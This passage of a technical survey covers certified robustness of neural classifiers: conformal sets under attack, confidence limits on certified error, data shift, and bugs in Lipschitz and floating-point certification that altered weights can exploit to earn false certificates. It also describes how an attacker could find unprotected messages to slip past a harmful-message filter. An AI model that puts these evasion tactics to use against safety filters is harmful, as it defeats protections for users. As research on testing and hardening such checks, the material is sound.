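Conformal prediction makes the same exchange by returning a set of labels instead of abstaining. Let r(x, y) be a score that is high when label y fits input x badly. The operator computes this score for n calibration inputs with their true labels, sorts the scores in ascending order, and sets the cut-off q to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input x, the set contains every label y with r(x, y) ≤ q. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the set's coverage, which is the probability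 that it contains the true label, is at least 1 − α.

An attack can raise the true label's score above q and remove it from the set. Gendler and colleagues introduced a remedy in 2022, which is to raise the cut-off to q + Δ. Any true label that was in the original set then remains in the new one, so coverage is still at least 1 − α under attack. This requires no margin assumption, but wrong labels that score between q and q + Δ also enter the set. If q = 0.2 and an image scores 0.1 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.9 for "truck", the ordinary set contains only "cat". With Δ = 0.2 it also contains "dog". With Δ = 0.7 it contains all three labels, so coverage is guaranteed but the set gives no information about the image.

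Gendler and colleagues obtain Δ from randomized smoothing. Their score is Φ⁻¹ of an average over noisy copies, so the cut-off rises by ε/σ, as *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, a cut-off corresponding to an average of 0.30 rises to one corresponding to 0.49. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) describes the resulting sets as often too large. The original method also ignored the error in estimating the average from samples. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the version that corrects for this error often produces trivial sets.

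Later work mostly focuses on making Δ smaller or easier to compute. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), Massena, Andéol and colleagues use 1-Lipschitz networks, which give a bound with almost no extra computation. They also show how to keep the small sets instead and calculate how much coverage an attack can remove. Coverage under attack is at least the share of inputs whose true label scores no more than q − Δ, so the loss is at most the share whose true label scores between q − Δ and q. They found a mistake similar to overfitting in an earlier guarantee by Gendler and colleagues, and they avoid it by measuring the share on a separate labelled sample.

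*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies conformal methods to abstention. Its test either approves a prediction or abstains, and is calibrated to limit how often it approves a prediction that an attack has flipped. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the test took one run of the network per image and approved 56% of images. A smoothing certificate took 1,950 runs per image and covered 70%.

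That 5% is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it doesn't hold for any particular class. So, like the pooled certified error, it guarantees nothing about harmful messages if they make up only 1% of the total. Conformal coverage is also an average, so it can be too low for one group and too high for another. Calibrating each group separately can equalize coverage, but *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) warns that the sizes of the sets can still be unfair.

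## Estimating margins from data and checking the bound itself

A proof based on a Lipschitz constant gives a sensitivity bound Δ that holds for every input. The share of inputs with M ≤ Δ depends on the input distribution, so an evaluator can only estimate it from a sample. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over a distribution of inputs and certified robust accuracy as a fraction of test samples, and they call the second a lower bound on the first. Certified accuracy never exceeds robust accuracy measured on the same test samples, but it can exceed robust accuracy over the whole distribution if the sample happens to contain unusually many inputs with large margins. A certified error rate for future inputs therefore needs a confidence limit.

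### Counting inputs with small margins

The evaluator fixes the network, Δ and the threshold, then collects labelled inputs from one class that were not used in those choices and counts how many have M ≤ Δ. If the n inputs are independent draws, the count k follows a binomial distribution whose unknown probability p is the class's certified error. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the largest p for which a count of k or lower has a probability of at least 5%. This limit falls below the true certified error in at most 5% of samples. When k = 0, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

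| Inputs of the class | Inputs with M ≤ Δ | Observed share | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 46 | 46% | 55% |
| 9,900 | 61 | 0.62% | 0.76% |

The last two rows show what an evaluator might see in 10,000 messages sent to the earlier filter, where 1% of messages are harmful and the certified error is 46% on harmful messages and 0.62% on harmless ones. The limit for harmless messages is within 0.2 percentage points of the observed share, but the limit for harmful ones is 9 points above it. Showing that the certified error on harmful messages is below 1% takes at least 299 of them, even if none has a small margin. A random sample of traffic would need about 30,000 messages to contain that many. Collecting harmful messages separately requires far fewer messages, and it works because the error within a class does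 not depend on the class mix.

To claim with 95% confidence that both limits hold, the evaluator can compute each at 97.5% confidence, which raises the limit for 0 in 300 from 1.0% to 1.2%.

The inputs must be independent. If 300 harmful messages are ten copies each of 30 templates, and all copies of a template have nearly the same margin, the sample is equivalent to about 30 independent messages, and the limit is closer to 9.5% than to 1.0%. The inputs must also not come from the network's training data. One of the networks that Béthune and colleagues trained on random labels had a certified error of 9% on its training images but 100% on held-out ones.

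Randomized smoothing adds a second source of random error, because it also estimates each input's margin from noisy copies of that input. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, then on average at most 0.1% of inputs receive a certificate despite having M ≤ Δ. To bound the share of inputs with M ≤ Δ, the evaluator can count the inputs without a certificate, compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on their share and add 0.1 percentage points.

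### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

An operator might try many thresholds on the 300 harmful messages and keep one at which none has a margin of Δ or less. The 1.0% limit then no longer applies, because the operator chose the threshold for its low count of such messages.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a limit that holds for all thresholds at once. A harmful message has M ≤ Δ when its score is at most t + Δ, so changing the threshold or the budget only changes the point at which the operator reads the same distribution of scores. With 95% probability, the true share of scores below any point exceeds the observed share by at most

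√(ln 20/(2n)),

wherever that point is. This is 7.1 percentage points for 300 messages and 1.2 points for 10,000. A count of 0 in 300 at a threshold chosen afterwards therefore supports a limit of only 7.1%.

Two alternatives can give tighter limits than the DKW inequality. If the operator lists 20 candidate thresholds in advance and computes each Clopper–Pearson limit at 99.75% confidence, all 20 hold together with 95% confidence. A count of 0 in 300 then gives a limit of 2.0%. If the operator instead chooses the threshold on one sample and counts on a fresh one, the limit returns to 1.0%. The DKW inequality is more useful for a published curve of certified accuracy against the budget, where a reader may look at any point. It covers only one network, so someone who picks the best of several still needs a fresh sample or a stricter confidence level for each.

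### When the data change

A valid Lipschitz bound still holds after the inputs change, but the count of small margins may not.

A change in the class mix is the easiest to handle, because the evaluator can reweight the class errors with the new priors. The decision rule may need adjusting too. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans, of which 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina), and tested them on a set with equal numbers of each class. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable under small image changes as its other answers. Adding log(new share / old share) to each class's logit raised the average recognition rate for drusen, over all their networks, from 14% to 53%. This correction shifts the margins differently in each class, so an evaluator would have to count them again.

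Allowing for new kinds of input within a class is harder. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of harmful messages is at most τ, the certified error rises by at most τ. With 0 in 300 and τ = 0.05, the limit rises from 1.0% to 6.0%. But an evaluator rarely has a trustworthy value for τ, since it depends on messages that nobody has sent yet.

An attacker can cause such a shift deliberately, because they choose which message to start from and the budget ε only limits how far they can alter it. If 1% of harmful messages have M ≤ Δ, someone who tries 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of including at least one without a certificate. Someone who can query the filter and see its scores can look for those messages directly, and the certified error on the messages they choose could then be 100%.

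### Measuring score changes instead of proving a bound

If no useful Lipschitz constant is available, an evaluator can measure how much the scores change under particular disturbances. Kalita and Singh do this with six mild operators: a rotation by 2°, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, weak Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their rule for certifying that none of these will flip a prediction has three steps:

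1. For each of n calibration images, apply every operator, measure the Euclidean length of each change in the logits, and multiply the largest by √2. Call the result R.
2. Sort the n values of R in ascending order and set the cut-off q to the one in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, this is the 951st.
3. Certify a new image if the top logit leads the runner-up by more than q.

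If an operator changes the predicted class of a certified image, the inequality proved earlier implies that the image's lead is at most its R, so R exceeds q. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, and the probability that it exceeds q is at most β. The rule needs no labels, and certifying a new image takes one run of the network.

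The probability β is taken over the calibration images, the new image and the operators' random noise together, so the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images, the actual probability that R exceeds q varies between calibration sets around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, not the share of certified images that flip. If the rule certifies only 1% of images, the first share is below 5% even if every certified image flips.

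Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs, covering seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, four image collections and three random seeds.

| β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
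| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run exceeded its limit. At β = 5%, roughly one certified image in a thousand flipped, far fewer than the guarantee allows. But the share of images certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs. In the CIFAR-10 case, the average could not have exceeded 5% even if every certified image had flipped.

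To turn the rule into an error bound, an evaluator must count every uncertified image as a possible error and add β. On average, about 77% of images are uncertified, so the bound is of little use for most of these networks. The rule works better for identifying a small group of predictions that the six operators are unlikely to change.

It also covers only those operators. On four CIFAR-10 networks that Kalita and Singh tested separately, a standard attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 succeeded 98% of the time. When they applied the rule to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using a cut-off taken from clean images, it certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted images. None of the certified images flipped, but the theorem no longer guaranteed that.

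### Bounds on the probability of a flip

Another approach is to bound each image's flip probability using its margin. The earlier bound, min(1, 2·L·ε/M), comes from applying Markov's inequality to the size of the logit change, and it adds nothing to the ordinary certificate. Its derivation mistakenly replaces the average change with the maximum, L·ε, and so loses the information that typical changes are smaller.

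Kalita and Singh add that the bound needs one budget for all operators, although their operators move images by very different distances. On one collection, the average Euclidean distance was 50.9 for the rotation and 2.6 for the noise. They also warn against a check that measures the logit change d for each image and confirms that no image with a margin above √2·‖d‖ changes predicted class. The inequality guarantees this result for any network, so the check can only reveal coding mistakes.

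Bounds computed from measured score changes are somewhat informative. Kalita and Singh compared several such bounds on the convolutional networks, where an operator flipped 5.4% of predictions on average.

| Bound on the flip probability | Average value |
|---|---|
| 1 if the margin is below the largest calibration change, otherwise 0 | 59.9% |
| Markov's inequality with the measured average change | 48.4% |
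| Markov's inequality with the measured average squared change | 38.8% |
| Share of calibration changes large enough to flip the image | 22.9% |
| The same share with a DKW correction | 26.8% |

Each image has its own margin, so the last two bounds evaluate the distribution of score changes at many points, which is why the DKW correction is appropriate. Without it, the observed flip rate exceeded the bound in 0.07% of the groups of images compared, while with it there were no violations in 5,040 groups across all 84 runs. These bounds use the same distribution of changes for every image, whatever its margin. That is reasonable for the convolutional networks, where the rank correlation between margin and score change was −0.02. It would fail for a network whose scores change more on low-margin images, and the DKW correction would not fix this.

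For attacks, the nearest equivalent is to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most of the networks, images with a larger lead in the logits were also further from the boundary, with correlations of up to 0.86, but the relation was much weaker in two. The paper proves that a cut-off on the lead can separate robust from non-robust images at every perturbation budget only if the lead and the distance rank the images in the same order. A Lipschitz bound alone does not ensure this. The search may also miss a closer boundary point, so the distances are upper estimates and an error rate derived from them may be too low.

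### When the Lipschitz constant is too small

Every count so far assumes that Δ is a valid bound. If Δ is too small, the count of inputs with M ≤ Δ is too low, and collecting more inputs only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

One source of such errors is power iteration, the usual method for estimating a weight matrix's spectral norm. It starts from a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies v by WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, and returns ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. For example, if a matrix stretches one coordinate by 2 and the other by 1.9, its spectral norm is 2, but the successive estimates starting from (1, 1) are 1.951, 1.956 and 1.961. Stopping at the first makes the constant 2.5% too low, and if the same happens in each of 20 layers, the product is 39% too low. If the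 starting vector is perpendicular to the most stretched direction, the method may never find that direction.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this n times. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is never below the spectral norm, so the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original W. For the same matrix, the bounds after zero, one, two and three steps are 2.76, 2.32, 2.13 and 2.05. Stopping early therefore weakens the certificate but keeps it valid.

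*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that the published code for GloRo, the training method with an extra class described earlier, can underestimate norms. The code uses power iteration and rescales the vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. With very small weights, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm is too low.

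To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST digits, with 98.45% accuracy and no defence against attacks. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, leaving the network's decisions and true sensitivity essentially unchanged, but the code computed a tiny Lipschitz constant. At a budget of ε = 1.58, it counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and certified. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images.

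The code's certified error was thus 1.58%, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 158 images in 10,000 is 1.8%. But the attacks imply a robust error of at least 87%. Attacking certified inputs is therefore a useful check, because a single confirmed success proves that the bound or its implementation is wrong, while finding none is weaker evidence that both are correct.

Tobler and colleagues found a second bug that affects inputs with no margin. When all the logits are equal, the code certifies the prediction for any budget, although the input lies on the decision boundary. Someone who knows the weights can search for an input whose logits are all zero. The team found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

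Their own certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification, and took a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. On three networks trained normally with GloRo, it certified at most 0.3 percentage points fewer images than the original code. The flaws therefore seem to matter little for honestly trained networks of this kind, but much more when the weights come from someone who may want a false certificate. The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and took 19 hours to compute the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network.

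### Rounding in the network itself

Like most robustness proofs, that proof still assumes that the network computes with real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) raises the same objection to an earlier theorem about networks that interval analysis can verify. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so results are rounded after each operation. Rounding can make the scores of two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the network as executed is not a Lipschitz function.

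A Lipschitz certificate is usually conservative, so it might hold despite rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the three networks from the earlier study, running them in 32-bit arithmetic. He found inputs that the verified program certified but whose label changed within the stated radius. These radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual budgets of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image.

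The search found false certificates after Murray altered the weights. He added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the additions almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't change. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1,000,000 are about 0.06 apart, so the hidden layer loses small differences, and further rounding errors build up in the output layer. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of them at ε = 0.3. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. These counts are minimums because the search was incomplete.

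No larger Lipschitz constant would solve this, so Murray adds a separate allowance for rounding. The computed margin at the original input may exceed the exact one by up to E₁, the exact margin may fall by Δ under the perturbation, and the computed margin at the perturbed input may be a further E₂ below the exact one. The prediction is safe if

computed margin > Δ + E₁ + E₂.

The method bounds E₁ and E₂ by tracking the rounding error through the network. Each layer can amplify the incoming error by roughly the layer's spectral norm, and it adds new error proportional to the size of its input. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run on the same input can tighten both bounds. The table gives the certified error with and without the allowances. HIGGS is a dataset of particle-physics measurements.

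| Data | ε | Clean error | Certified error, exact arithmetic | With rounding allowance | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 10.9% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 40.9% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 42.3% | 64.1% | 83.0% | 72.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost the most certificates because its inputs are large compared with the budget ε. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while Δ grows with ε, and on CIFAR-10 the input is about 207 times as long as the budget. A network of the same design for handwritten characters, where the ratio is 35, lost certificates on 1.2% of test images, compared with 27.2% for CIFAR-10.

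The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual budgets. It also cut the time needed to compute spectral norms for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to about 20 seconds, by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a bound on its rounding error. A proof assistant checked the theorems, but the certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof. In 16-bit arithmetic, the rounding allowance is so large that the method certifies no inputs.
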